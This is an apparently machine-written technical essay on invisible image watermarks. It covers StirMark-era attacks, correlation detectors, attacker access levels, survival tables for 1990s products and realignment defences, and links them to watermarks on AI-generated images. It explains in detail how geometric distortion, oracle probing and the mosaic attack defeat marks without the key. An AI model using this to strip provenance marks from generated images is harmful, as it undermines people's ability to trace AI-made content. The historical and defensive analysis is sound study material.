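# Image watermark attacks of the StirMark era and the survival of watermarks on AI-generated images

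## What an invisible watermark is and what it means to attack one without the key

A digital watermark is a signal in an image that a program can detect but a viewer does not notice. In the 1990s, software companies sold watermarks to copyright owners who wanted to trace copies of their pictures. AI companies now add them to the pictures their models generate so that people can check where a picture came from. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of generative AI to mark what their models produce in a machine-readable format (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, *SoK*, 2024).

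A mark is of little use for either purpose unless it stays readable after people have handled the picture, including people who want to remove it. In 1997 and 1998 a small free program, StirMark, made the marks of most commercial systems unreadable by bending and resampling pictures very slightly, without using a secret key. Researchers now report defeating marks on AI-generated images, again with neither the key nor the detector. Can we predict from StirMark's success whether today's marks will survive an attacker who lacks the key? That depends partly on the key, which does less for a watermark than for a cipher.

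### Embedding, key and detector

*Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) describes embedding as a function that takes an image, a mark and a key and returns the marked image. The key is usually the seed of a random number generator. The embedding program uses the seed to generate a pattern and changes the image slightly to match. Anyone with the same seed can generate the pattern again, but the changes look like noise to everyone else. The detector takes an image and the key, scores how strongly the pattern is present, and reports a mark when the score passes a threshold. Some marks convey only their presence, while others also carry a message that the detector reads out as bits, such as a customer's serial number or the version of the model that made the picture.

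The 1999 survey also borrows a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the opponent knows the method, so that security lies only in the choice of key. The rule is sound for watermarks, but a secret key protects them less than it protects encrypted messages. A spy who intercepts an encrypted letter gains nothing by shredding it, because the spy wants to read it. Someone attacking a watermark only needs to destroy it while leaving the picture unharmed. Without the key, the attacker can't work out the pattern and subtract it, but can still disturb the whole image a little and hope to ruin the pattern before damaging the picture.

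An informed detector uses the original, unmarked image, while a blind detector works without it. Having the original helps a great deal, because the picture itself acts as noise that is far stronger than the mark. *Fundamental Performance Limits of Power-Spectrum Condition-Compliant Watermarks* (Su and Girod, 2000) calculated the difference for one family of marks. To hold errors to one in a million after an attack of a given severity, an informed detector needed 10,000 samples of the signal and a blind one needed 100,000. Someone checking a picture found on the web doesn't have the original, so detectors for that job have to be blind.

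### The correlation detector

The simplest blind detector works by correlation, and most of the marks of the 1990s make sense once one has seen it work. Linnartz, in *Method and arrangement for detecting a watermark using statistical characteristics*, a patent assigned to Philips, sets it out for a black-and-white image. The key fixes a value w(n) of +1 or −1 for every pixel n. The embedder adds this pattern, multiplied by some strength a, to the pixel brightnesses. To test an image with pixel values q(n), the detector multiplies each pixel by the corresponding +1 or −1 and adds up the products:

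y = w(1)q(1) + w(2)q(2) + … + w(N)q(N)

This kind of mark is a spread-spectrum watermark, a weak pseudorandom pattern spread over many pixels or frequencies. It can't be detected from any single pixel, only by summing the evidence across the whole pattern.

Take an image of 256 by 256 pixels, so that N is 65,536. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the pixel values vary around their average with a standard deviation σ of 40. (The detector subtracts the average first.) The embedder adds the pattern at strength 2, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by 2 levels, which is hard to see. Now consider what each pixel contributes to the sum. The mark contributes exactly 2 every time, since +1 times +2 and −1 times −2 are both 2. The picture contributes its own brightness with a random sign, and these contributions mostly cancel. Over the whole image the mark adds up to 2 × 65,536 = 131,072,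 while the leftover from the picture has a standard deviation of only 40 × √65,536 = 10,240. Dividing one by the other gives the expected score in standard deviations:

expected score = a√N / σ = 2 × 256 / 40 = 12.8

An unmarked image scores around 0, give or take 1. If the detector reports a mark at any score above 6, its false-positive rate under a normal distribution is about one in a billion, and it misses an untouched marked image about five times in a trillion. These figures assume an idealised model of pictures. Both error rates depend on the ratio of the mark's energy to the picture's, here 4 to 1,600. *Modelling the false alarm and missed detection rate for electronic watermarks* (Linnartz, Kalker and colleagues, 1998) analyses detectors in terms of this ratio. Busy pictures have a larger σ than plain ones, so a fixed threshold on the raw sum y would produce more false alarms on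 them. Linnartz's patent describes a method that deals with this by measuring σ for each image and setting the threshold accordingly.

The same arithmetic shows that a tiny shift can harm detection far more than visible noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10, enough to produce visible grain, raises the total variation from 40 to about 41.2 and lowers the expected score from 12.8 to 12.4. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice, lowers the expected score to 0, because the detector now pairs each pixel with its neighbour's +1 or −1 and the mark's contributions cancel like everything else. The pattern is still in the image at full strength, but it is one pixel away from where the detector looks, a loss of alignment called desynchronisation. *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003), which used the same kind of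 +1 and −1 sequence in music, lists the need for perfect synchronisation first among the technique's disadvantages.

### Invisibility, message length and robustness

For a given picture, a designer can raise the score by increasing the strength a or spreading the mark over more pixels. Increasing a soon makes the mark visible. Spreading the mark is limited by the number of pixels in the picture, and encoding a message uses them up.

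Suppose the owner of the example image wants to hide 64 bits instead of just a yes or no. A simple way is to cut the image into 64 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and let each block carry one bit, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. The expected score for each block is now only 2 × 32 / 40 = 1.6 standard deviations, so the detector gets about one bit in eighteen wrong even before anyone attacks the image. To give every bit the old margin of 12.8, the embedder would need a strength of 16, which would make the picture visibly speckled. Error-correcting codes ease this tradeoff between reliability and visibility, but they use some of the bits to protect the others.

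Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, thought this trade-off would limit what anyone could build. In 1997 the record industry's international federation had asked for an inaudible mark that carried 20 bits per second, survived a long list of distortions, and could not be removed in any other way without ruining the sound. They concluded that any system that tried to meet the whole list would fail, because a mark robust enough to do so would have far too little room for the message.

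### What the attacker has to work with

How hard a mark is to defeat depends on how much access the attacker has to the detector. An attacker with full access has a copy of the detector with the key inside. Kirovski and Malvar warn that anyone who breaks open a single music player containing such a detector, for instance with a debugger, can extract the secret sequence and recreate the unmarked recording. In the image example, the attacker subtracts the pattern at strength 2, which returns the score to about 0 and leaves the picture slightly better than before the attack.

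An attacker with oracle access cannot look inside the detector but can submit images and see the results, which is often enough to remove a watermark. In their 1998 paper, Petitcolas and colleagues describe how such an attacker makes small changes to the image until the decoder can no longer find the mark. A numerical score helps the attacker more than a yes or no, so Zhao and colleagues list the detail of the feedback as a separate attacker capability. The detector's operator can refuse to answer for too many variants of one picture, but only while the detector stays on the operator's own server or in tamper-proof hardware.

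A more limited attacker knows only the method, and this is the opponent Kerckhoffs had in mind. The 1998 paper contains an example involving echo hiding, an audio scheme that stores bits as echoes about a millisecond long. StirMark-like jitter did not defeat it, so the three researchers used their knowledge of the scheme to write a program that estimated the echo's delay and loudness from the recording and cancelled the echo.

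The no-box attacker has the least access, with no key, no copy of the detector and no way to query it. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a strict version in which the attacker does not even know what type of mark the image carries. This attacker can still generate marked images from the target system and has full use of a public image model that adds no mark. "No-box" therefore limits the attacker's access to the detector but not their other tools, which in 1997 amounted to an ordinary image-processing program.

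StirMark belongs at the far end, in the strict version. The program read an image, distorted it at random and wrote it out again. In *StirMark*, the web page that accompanied the program, Kuhn (1997) calls it "not targeted against any specific steganographic algorithm", steganography being the general art of hiding messages. However, Kuhn advised users to increase the distortion if the default did not remove the mark, which they had to run a detector to find out. Users who did this had a little oracle access. The results at default settings involve no such access, so they are the ones to compare with no-box attacks today.

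### Evasion and forgery

Evasion means getting a marked image past the detector. Forgery means getting the detector to report a mark on an image that the mark's owner never marked, for instance to pass off a genuine photograph as AI-generated. Defending against one can make the other easier. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a mark survives editing, a person can generate a harmless picture, edit it into a harmful one and blame the company whose mark it still carries. The subject here is evasion, and forgery is discussed only where a defence against one affects the other.

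Cao and colleagues count an evasion as successful when the detector's score falls below the threshold and the picture still looks the same. The attack may have erased the pattern, or it may have left the pattern intact but kept the detector from finding it, as the one-pixel shift does. Su and Girod excluded the second kind of attack from their analysis because it does not remove the watermark and a more sophisticated receiver should be able to realign itself. They were optimistic about how much work realignment would take, but the distinction matters. Improving the detector can undo a misalignment, even for pictures already in circulation, but it cannot recover a pattern that has been erased.

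### Reporting detection and image quality

Researchers usually report detection as the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). They run the detector on many unmarked images, set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed, and count how many attacked, marked images still score above it. The choice of threshold can determine whether an attack appears to fail or to succeed almost completely. Suppose an attack on the example image lowers the expected score from 12.8 to 4. The threshold for 1% false positives is about 2.3, so the detector still catches 95% of the attacked images. At the threshold of 6, which gives one false alarm in a billion, it catches about 2%. The 1% standard would be impractical for a service that checks a billion pictures, since it would wrongly flag ten million of them if they were all unmarked.

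For watermarks that carry a message, attacks are usually measured by bit accuracy, the share of bits read correctly. Guessing gives 50%, so a result near 50% suggests that the message is gone. The longer the message, the closer to 50% the result must be. With 64 bits, guessing yields 32 correct bits on average with a standard deviation of 4, so an accuracy of 60% is 1.6 standard deviations above chance. With 1,024 bits, the same accuracy is 6.4 standard deviations above chance, and the owner would have strong evidence that the image once carried the message, despite no longer being able to read it directly.

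Image quality is harder to measure. Older measures compare two images pixel by pixel. The standard one, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared difference between the images, on a logarithmic scale. Higher is better, and the example mark, which changes every pixel by 2, gives about 42 decibels. Petitcolas and colleagues had already found pixel-based measures unsatisfactory in 1999. They handle geometric distortion badly. For example, a one-pixel shift changes the values along every edge and lowers PSNR a great deal, though no viewer would notice it. Newer work therefore also reports a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares an image-recognition network's responses to the two images and comes closer to human judgement. Some studies ask people to judge the quality themselves.

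A removal result needs to report both detection and image quality, because either is easy to achieve alone. Replacing the picture with a grey rectangle reduces detection to nothing, while returning it untouched keeps the quality perfect. Zhao and colleagues show formally that no scheme with a low false-positive rate can be robust to a process that ignores its input, because such a process can output a different, unmarked picture. Robustness can therefore only mean surviving changes that leave the picture worth having. A precise quality score does not settle who judges that. Petitcolas and colleagues remarked in their 1999 survey that pirates often accept lower quality than owners do, so an attack that does more damage than the owner would tolerate may still suit the person who runs it.

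## The first commercial watermarks and how StirMark broke them

### What the companies sold

The most widely used image watermark of the 1990s came from Digimarc, a small company in Portland, Oregon. Its founder, Geoffrey Rhoads, had been removing atmospheric effects from telescope photographs and wanted a way to prove that the results were his. In June 1995 Digimarc announced "irremovable signatures" in a press release, which the Norwegian news site digi.no (1996) carried as *Digimarc Corp. Announces New Copyright Protection Technology*. The signatures were a kind of spread-spectrum watermark that combined the owner's information with a random code pattern and was added faintly to the picture. Digimarc claimed that nobody could detect or remove a signature without the code, that any small section of the picture contained the whole signature, and that it would survive copying, printing, scanning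 and compression. The company also claimed that damaging a picture enough to destroy the signature would leave a thief with nothing worth selling. The press release gave no test results.

Adobe agreed in 1996 to include the PictureMarc software in Photoshop 4.0. By February 1997, PictureMarc also came with CorelDRAW 7 and Micrografx Picture Publisher, according to an exhibitor's entry on the Archimuse website (1997). Photographers paid $150 a year for an ID number, and Photoshop displayed a copyright symbol when anyone opened a marked picture.

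Jim Pickerell, who wrote a newsletter for stock photographers, was one of the few outsiders to try the software before its release. In *Improved Water Marking*, Pickerell (1996) reported that the default setting caused no visible damage and that the reader found the mark over 90% of the time. Nobody had attacked these pictures, so the reader may have missed nearly one marked picture in ten even without an attack. Pickerell gave the same figure for pictures scanned from a printed page, though he had not been able to test that himself. He accepted that someone could in theory write a program to remove the mark. He expected it to cost far more than the usage fees it would save, but thirteen months later Kuhn was distributing StirMark for free.

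Digimarc's thinking about robustness came from communications engineering. Scott Carr, the company's director of business development, told Tech Monitor, "Our position is that a noisy environment is what you do to a picture." On this view, the watermark is a transmission and any editing is interference. The analogy suits compression, blurring and added grain, which all change pixel values, and a pattern spread over thousands of pixels withstands such changes well. But it is a poor description of edits that move pixels to new positions while barely changing their values.

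Competitors used a range of techniques. SysCoP, by Koch and Zhao, adjusted selected frequency values, of the kind JPEG compression also uses, until they were in a particular order of size. Signum Technologies sold SureSign, and Alpha Tec sold EIKONAmark. JK_PGS came from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, as part of a European project called TALISMAN. Cox, Kilian and colleagues at the electronics company NEC put the mark in the picture's strongest frequency components, reasoning that an attacker could not change those much without spoiling the picture (*A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, 1996). They claimed the mark was robust to rotation, translation, cropping and scaling as well as to compression.

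Buyers had little evidence to compare these products. As Petitcolas and Anderson complained in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (1999), makers chose their own criteria and sample pictures. Most of the literature dealt with compression, noise, blurring, rescaling and cropping, but often ignored rotation. Very few makers published extensive tests, and some simply declared their marks robust to common processing and geometric distortions "when used on some standard images".

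PictureMarc also had weak password protection. Its ID numbers were public and a two-digit password protected each one, so there were only a hundred passwords to try. In August 1997 someone posted instructions on the internet for switching off the password check with a debugger and writing a new mark over an existing one. A better implementation could have prevented some of this, but StirMark was harder to defend against because it didn't touch the software.

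### From audio jitter to missing columns

Petitcolas and two colleagues started with audio schemes, some of which hid a message in the least significant bits of samples selected by a key. The researchers cut a recording into chunks of 500 samples, deleted or duplicated one sample at random in each, and rejoined the chunks, which were now 499 or 501 samples long. After some filtering, the change was almost imperceptible, even in classical music. But the detector could no longer find the marked bits, because it located them by counting samples from the beginning and their positions had shifted.

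The error also changes randomly over the song. If each chunk independently gains or loses a sample with equal probability, the offset after m chunks is typically about √m samples. A three-minute song at 44,100 samples per second has about 15,900 chunks, so by the end the detector is likely to be misaligned by around 126 samples. A single correction for the whole song would fix only the stretches where the offset happened to match it.

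The researchers soon found a gentler method than deleting whole samples. They resampled each chunk at a slightly higher or lower rate, which spread the gain or loss evenly across it. The size of the change is limited by the listener's sense of pitch. Let α be the largest relative change of frequency that a listener misses, n the length of a chunk in samples, and k the number of samples gained or lost. A stretched chunk differs from a squeezed one beside it by 2k samples, so k can be at most αn/2. For pure tones, α is about 0.1%, which allows a change of one sample in 2,000. In a voice recording, they altered far more, up to one sample in 50, without any perceptible effect.

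They attacked pictures the same way, deleting some columns of pixels and duplicating others to keep the width unchanged. They then tried the result on SysCoP's own demonstration software, which had detected a valid watermark in the marked picture and retrieved its label. The software found no watermark in the altered copy and displayed a message that the picture "has been tampered or has not been watermarked".

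Deleting one column of pixels and duplicating another would be enough to defeat the simple correlation detector from the previous section. On a marked 256-by-256 picture, the detector's expected score was 12.8 standard deviations, and it reported a mark at anything above 6. If an attacker deletes column 28 and duplicates column 228, the 200 columns in between move one pixel to the left and their contributions to the mark's total cancel out. Only the other 56 columns stay aligned, so the expected score falls to 12.8 × 56/256 = 2.8. Nearly every remaining pixel keeps its exact value.

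### How StirMark distorted a picture

Most serious image watermarking schemes could withstand a single ordinary operation, such as rotation, resizing or compression. Petitcolas and colleagues noticed that these schemes failed when several operations were combined, and this led to StirMark. The first version applied a slight random distortion to the whole picture in three steps.

1. It moved the four corners. Any point M in a picture with corners A, B, C and D can be written as M = u[vA + (1 − v)D] + (1 − u)[vB + (1 − v)C], where u and v, both between 0 and 1, fix the point's position relative to the corners. StirMark moved each corner by a small random amount and kept u and v the same, so every other point moved along with the corners. The result was a slight mixture of stretching, shearing, shifting and rotation. By Kuhn's default settings a corner could move inwards by up to 2% of the shorter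 side, which is about five pixels in a 256-pixel picture, and outwards by less than one.

2. It calculated new pixel values. After the corners have moved, the new pixels no longer line up with the old ones. For each new pixel the program worked out which point in the old picture it came from, usually somewhere between pixels, and estimated the brightness there from the surrounding values. An early version used linear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels and blurred the picture too much. The researchers replaced it with a sinc filter, in which the estimated brightness at (x, y) is the sum over nearby pixels (i, j) of sinc(x − i) × sinc(y − j) × f(i, j), where f(i, j) is the old brightness. In theory this reconstructs a photographic image perfectly.

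3. It altered the tones. A smooth random error changed each colour value by at most 1.5 levels out of 255, roughly what a scanner's electronics might do.

Kuhn compared the whole process to printing a picture on a high-quality printer and scanning it in again, which Digimarc had promised its marks would survive. The changes were practically unnoticeable after one pass but became visible after a few.

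Version 2 added two more movements. The first was a smooth bend that displaced pixels most at the picture's centre and hardly at all at its borders. The second was a finer ripple, λ sin(ω<sub>x</sub>x) sin(ω<sub>y</sub>y) + n(x, y), where λ sets the height of the ripple, the two ω values set its spacing, and n(x, y) is a random number for each pixel. The researchers then compressed the picture with JPEG at medium quality to make the distortions most effective.

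StirMark could disrupt a watermark without locating its pattern. It shifted different parts of the image by slightly different amounts, which would misalign any pattern whose detector checked for it at fixed positions.

### Why so little movement was enough

Shifting the example picture by one pixel lowers the expected score from 12.8 to 0, and a small rotation lowers it almost as much. A one-degree rotation about the centre moves each pixel horizontally by π/180, or about 0.0175, times its vertical distance from the centre, and vertically by the same fraction of its horizontal distance. Either movement reaches half a pixel at a distance of about 29 pixels, and beyond that the detector pairs the pixel with the wrong +1 or −1. Only a central square about 57 pixels wide, or 5% of the picture, stays aligned, so the expected score falls to 12.8 × 0.05, or about 0.6, which an unmarked picture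 would often exceed by chance.

The mark is still there, however, and rotating the picture back by one degree would restore most of the score if the two rotations did not damage the pattern. The amount of damage depends on the interpolation. Suppose someone uses linear interpolation to shift the example picture half a pixel across and half a pixel down, and then to shift it back. Every pixel is back where it started, but its value is now a weighted average in which the original value has a weight of only a quarter. The rest comes from its neighbours, whose +1s and −1s are unrelated to its own. If the picture is smooth and its overall variation hardly changes, the expected score is therefore about 3.2, which is below the threshold despite perfect alignment. With ideal sinc interpolation, the same two shifts restore the original almost exactly.

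Petitcolas and colleagues worried that, with the blurrier filter, people could dispute whether they had really removed a mark without harming the picture. The better filter kept StirMark's output sharp and left more of the mark in the picture, so when detectors failed, misalignment was more clearly the cause. StirMark was still not purely an attack on alignment, though it was mainly one, because its final JPEG compression discards fine detail and with it part of any pattern that varies from pixel to pixel.

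The bend in version 2 was aimed at better detectors. A detector that tries every possible shift will find a mark that has only been shifted, and one that also tries a range of angles and sizes will find a mark after rotation and scaling. But no single shift, angle or size matches a bent picture. Suppose a bend moves the centre of the example picture three pixels sideways and leaves the edges in place, with the displacement following half a sine wave in each direction. A detector trying whole-pixel shifts can align at most about 35% of the picture at once. The best expected score is 4.5, below the threshold of 6, and this detector would need a higher threshold because more attempts produce more false alarms. The finer ripple makes detection harder still by disturbing the alignment inside each region.

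A viewer notices hardly any of this, because people recognise a face or a building by the arrangement of its parts. That arrangement stays almost unchanged when an eye and everything around it move by three pixels. But if a watermark pattern changes at every pixel, a correlation detector must be aligned with it to within about half a pixel.

### What survived

Petitcolas and colleagues listed seven marking schemes that their attacks broke or exposed, but published no survival rates for them. They suggested that any image mark unable to survive StirMark's default settings was "unacceptably easy to break", and said that this ruled out most commercial schemes. In September 1998, Petitcolas and Anderson published survival rates for six products in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems*. They marked five pictures with each product, as strongly as they could without obvious damage, and put each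 marked picture through 42 transformations. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the mark survived, converted from their 20-point scale where necessary. Giovanni was a product of the company Blue Spike.

| | PictureMarc 1.51 | SureSign 3.0 | EIKONAmark 3.01 | JK_PGS 1.0 | Giovanni 1.1 | SysCoP 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring and other filters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
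| JPEG compression | 56 | 72 | 90 | 46 | 12 | 58 |
| Scaling | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Cropping | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Rotation | 82 | 58 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Horizontal flip | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StirMark 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StirMark 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EIKONAmark shows most clearly how little a watermark's resistance to compression and filtering indicated about its resistance to geometric changes. It withstood compression better than any of the others, even at settings that left the pictures with little commercial value, and it survived every filter. Yet it failed every geometric test, including simple mirroring. SysCoP followed much the same pattern, and both products could be defeated by attacks simpler than StirMark.

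PictureMarc and SureSign usually survived rotation, scaling and cropping, so their readers must have had some way to handle changes of position. Digimarc patented the use of "embedded calibration data" for this kind of mark in 1997. The tests used five pictures per product, so a score of 80% against StirMark 1.0 means the mark survived in four of them. The bending and rippling in version 2.2 defeated both products completely.

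In the 1998 figures, StirMark 1.0 reliably defeated four of the six products, and only version 2.2 defeated all six. Kuhn had reported a stronger result in November 1997, when he wrote that StirMark could make the marks of all the tools he had found, including Digimarc's and SureSign's, unrecognisable "more or less reliably". He also said that the attack worked best when followed by JPEG compression, which may account for part of the difference.

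The results came from only thirty pictures, and the exact percentages could easily change with others. Petitcolas and Anderson judged image quality by eye, used the products' default parameters, and warned readers to compare the products with great care, since some served different purposes. The bottom row is harder to dismiss, because no product's mark survived in any of its five pictures. The two researchers repeated the test in early 1999 with newer software, six pictures and a minimum image quality for most of the marked copies. Digimarc's mark then survived random geometric distortion 17% of the time, while SureSign's mark and one from the University of Geneva never survived it.

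### The NEC mark and the missing realignment

The NEC method wasn't in that table, but it supplied the best-known number in the 1998 paper. Petitcolas and colleagues marked a photograph of King's College Chapel in Cambridge, using the settings that Cox and colleagues had suggested. The embedder takes the 1,000 largest values in the picture's frequency description and multiplies each one by 1 + 0.1x, where x is a random number drawn from a normal distribution. The 1,000 values of x are the mark. The detector subtracts the original picture's frequency values from those of the test picture, works out a new list of x values from the differences, and measures how similar it is to the real list. Written as a formula, with X for the real list and X* for the recovered one, the score is

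similarity = (X · X*) / √(X* · X*)

An unrelated list scores about 0, give or take 1. The marked photograph scored 21.08 before StirMark and 3.74 after it, well below the detector's threshold for reporting a mark. An unrelated list would score 3.74 or more only about once in 11,000 tries, so the detector was probably still picking up a trace of the mark.

The result looks especially damaging because this informed detector has the original picture to subtract, but subtraction only works if the two pictures line up. Subtracting a photograph from a copy that has shifted by a pixel or two leaves the outline of every arch and window, usually much stronger than a faint watermark. The original is then of little help and can even add interference.

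Petitcolas and colleagues describe marking the picture, applying StirMark and testing for the mark, but they don't mention realigning the distorted copy with the original. If they skipped this step, which is the natural reading, the score of 3.74 comes from an informed detector that didn't use the original to correct the geometry. An owner who had the original would try that correction first. Cox and colleagues' claim of robustness to rotation and scaling is easiest to defend if the owner does this, and the chapel experiment doesn't test that case.

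An experiment published a year later suggests that realignment would have helped. In *Recovering Watermarks from Images*, Duric, Johnson and Jajodia (1999) picked out distinctive points in an original picture, found the same points in a distorted copy, calculated the stretch, rotation and shift that best mapped one set onto the other, and then reversed them. In one case, they had applied StirMark to a marked picture, and they estimated a stretch of about 2.6% in width and 0.5% in height, with a shift of about one pixel in each direction. The mark became visible in the difference between the copy and the original only after they corrected the distortion.

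That was a different type of watermark, and the three researchers judged its recovery in this case by looking at the difference image, so we can't infer from their result what the chapel photograph would have scored. Their correction also dealt only with movements that apply evenly across the picture, such as stretching and rotation, and could not straighten the bend in StirMark 2. Still, their result shows that StirMark could hide a mark without destroying it. The fall from 21.08 to 3.74 is therefore good evidence that an automatic detector would have missed the marked photograph, but it does little to show that the owner could no longer have proved the mark was there.

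### The mosaic attack

Petitcolas and colleagues also found a way to evade detection without changing any pixels. At the time, at least one company ran a crawler that downloaded pictures from the web and checked each for a watermark. The researchers wrote a program that cut a marked picture into smaller rectangles, saved them as separate files, and generated a web page that placed them side by side. The page looked identical to the marked original in a browser, but the crawler downloaded and checked each piece separately.

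For their demonstration, they marked a picture of 350 by 280 pixels with PictureMarc. On his web page *‘mosaïc’ attack*, Petitcolas explains that marking methods work poorly on pictures smaller than about 100 by 100 pixels, which have too little room for the message. A 64-by-64 piece of the example picture contains a sixteenth of its pixels. The score grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it falls from 12.8 to 3.2, even if the detector knows which part of the pattern belongs to the piece. Digimarc had said in 1995 that its whole signature would fit in a small section of a picture, so the demonstration directly tested how small that section could be.

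A crawler could defend against this by assembling the page as a browser does and looking for marks in the finished picture, where the watermark would be intact. This would take more work, and a website could make it harder still by scrambling the picture and unscrambling it with a small program in the visitor's browser. The weakness lay in how the crawler collected pictures, so a stronger watermark would have helped only if it could be detected in smaller pieces.

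### What the researchers concluded

Petitcolas and colleagues concluded from these attacks that, given a particular marking scheme, they could invent a distortion, or a combination of distortions, that made the mark unreadable but left the picture as valuable as before. They were not restricted to the distortions that printers and scanners produce, or to those on anyone's list of requirements. Even if a designer prepared for every distortion that seemed likely, an attacker could choose another. The researchers wrote that it was an open question whether any scheme could withstand such an attacker.

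The researchers still thought that practical schemes for most realistic requirements were "probably feasible", and they explicitly rejected the conclusion that watermarking had failed. They argued that the "marking problem" was really many problems with different requirements, and that most real uses did not need a mark that could survive everything. For example, a company that audits radio broadcasts needs a mark that survives ordinary interference between transmitter and receiver, but nobody in that chain is trying to remove it.

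They also expected the schemes to improve. In cryptography, researchers had proposed ciphers, others had broken them, and stronger ciphers and eventually a body of theory had followed. The three saw their results as the start of the same process. In 1998 they had evidence mainly that schemes could be broken, since defences had only begun to appear.

Their most practical suggestion was that designers draw on the large literature on signal recognition when building the detector. They wrote that "the real problem is not so much inserting the marks as recognising them afterwards."

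## How designers restored alignment, and what it cost

Petitcolas and Kuhn wrote in *StirMark 3.1*, the manual for the 1999 version, that StirMark's distortions "do not remove the watermark per se". The distortions only stop the detector from finding it. Over the next ten years, designers therefore tried to build detectors that could work out how a picture had been distorted, and watermarks that would help the detectors do so.

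Most of these repairs dealt with changes that affect the whole picture evenly. Any combination of stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting sends a point (x, y) to

x′ = ax + by + e, y′ = cx + dy + f

and is known as an affine transformation. Once the detector knows the six numbers a to f, it can put every pixel back. StirMark's bend and ripple move each region differently, so six numbers are not enough, as Dugelay and Petitcolas, in *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions*, pointed out.

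### Trying every alignment

The most direct way to restore alignment is to search for it during detection, leaving the mark unchanged. The detector tries many combinations of rotation, scale and shift on the test image, computes the usual correlation for each, and reports a mark if any score passes the threshold.

The mark in the 256-by-256 example picture scores 12.8 when aligned. A search over 360 rotations, 100 scales and 65,536 shifts tries about 2.4 billion alignments. The old threshold of 6 gives a false alarm about once in a billion tries, so searching an unmarked picture would produce 2.3 false alarms on average. The designer has to raise the threshold to about 8 to bring the false-alarm rate for the whole search down to one in a million. At that threshold, the detector misses only about one marked picture in a million.

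A real search would need finer steps. With one-degree steps, the picture can still be half a degree off, which leaves only a fifth of it aligned and lowers the expected score to 2.6. Testing ten times as many rotations and ten times as many scales would fix this. The search would then cover 236 billion alignments, but the threshold would rise only to 8.6, because unmarked pictures so rarely produce very high scores.

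The bigger drawback is the computation required. Testing the original 2.4 billion alignments one by one takes about 150 trillion multiplications, or 18 days on a computer that does 100 million a second. A standard shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, tests all the shifts for a given rotation and scale together, which cuts the time to about an hour. An owner preparing a court case could wait an hour, but a crawler checking millions of pictures could not spend that long on each one. The finer search takes a hundred times longer.

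In *Exhaustive geometrical search and the false positive watermark detection probability*, Lichtenauer, Setyawan and colleagues (2003) considered false positives the more important problem and showed that their rate depends on the particular image and key. The calculation above assumes that scores follow a normal distribution even eight standard deviations from the average, which may not hold for a picture with a strong repeating texture. It also assumes a strong mark. A weaker mark that scored 7 when aligned would usually pass a threshold of 6 and usually fail one of 8.

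Merhav's *An Information–Theoretic View of Watermark Embedding–Detection and Geometric Attacks* proved that exhaustive search is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its disadvantage becomes negligible as the signal gets longer. The proof compares a detector that tries all M possible movements with one that is told which movement the attacker used. The searching detector misses no more marks, because the correct alignment is among those it tries. Its false-positive rate is at most M times as high. If the informed detector's rate falls exponentially with the number of samples n, as e<sup>−λn</sup>, and M grows more slowly than exponentially, the factor M does not change λ in the long run.

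The proof makes several assumptions:

- The picture's samples are statistically independent.
- The attacker chooses at random from a known set of movements.
- Each movement only rearranges the samples, so no information is lost.
- The detector bases its decision on a limited set of statistics.

Photographs break the first assumption, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and most rotations break the third, since they require interpolation.

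StirMark's bending may also violate the condition on M. If each 16-by-16 block of the example picture could move independently to any of nine positions, its 256 blocks would have 9<sup>256</sup> possible arrangements, a number with 245 digits. A smooth bend allows far fewer, because neighbouring blocks move together. But if they do so only over some fixed distance, the number of possible bends still grows exponentially with the size of the picture, and Merhav's result no longer applies. Even where it does apply, it concerns error rates and does not limit how long the search takes.

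### Turning rotation and scaling into shifts

Designers could avoid much of the search by putting the mark where moving the picture affects it less. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a direction, a spacing, a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). Shifting the picture changes the phases but leaves the magnitudes alone, apart from effects at the edges. A detector that reads the mark from the magnitudes therefore doesn't need to try 65,536 shifts.

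Rotating the picture rotates the map of magnitudes by the same angle, and enlarging the picture shrinks the map by the same factor. Both changes become shifts when the map is redrawn in log-polar form, with the angle along one axis and the logarithm of the distance from the centre along the other. Turning the picture by 10 degrees then shifts the map 10 degrees along the angle axis. Doubling the picture's size halves every distance r, and since log(r/2) = log r − log 2, the map shifts by log 2 along the other axis. Taking a second Fourier transform and again keeping only the magnitudes removes the effect of these shifts too. Joseph Ó Ruanaidh and Thierry Pun of the University of Geneva proposed this combination, called the Fourier–Mellin transform, for watermarks in 1998.

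In theory, this method replaces billions of comparisons with one, but redrawing the map involves interpolation, which weakens a faint pattern, and dropping the phases twice throws away much of the information in the picture. Pereira and Pun (2000), in *Robust template matching for affine resistant image watermarks*, also noted that log-polar maps can detect only rotation and scaling, which are just part of the affine family. Stretching a picture only in width changes distances on the map by different factors in different directions, so no single shift can match them.

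### Hidden reference peaks and how to remove them

Pereira and Pun's own solution was a template, a set of artificial peaks in the map of Fourier magnitudes that carries no message and is used only to detect how the picture has changed. They placed the peaks along two lines through the centre of the map, at angles and distances determined by the key, and set each peak to the local average plus two standard deviations. They embedded the message elsewhere in the same map.

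A stretch, shear or rotation keeps each of these lines straight and multiplies all the distances along it by the same factor. This gives the detector a quick way to search:

1. It finds all the local peaks in the test picture's map and sorts them by angle.
2. It looks for lines on which the distances match the template's after multiplication by a single factor.
3. It uses the two matching lines to calculate a, b, c and d. Each line supplies two facts, its new angle and its factor, which is just enough for four unknowns.
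4. It works out where the message has moved to and reads it there.

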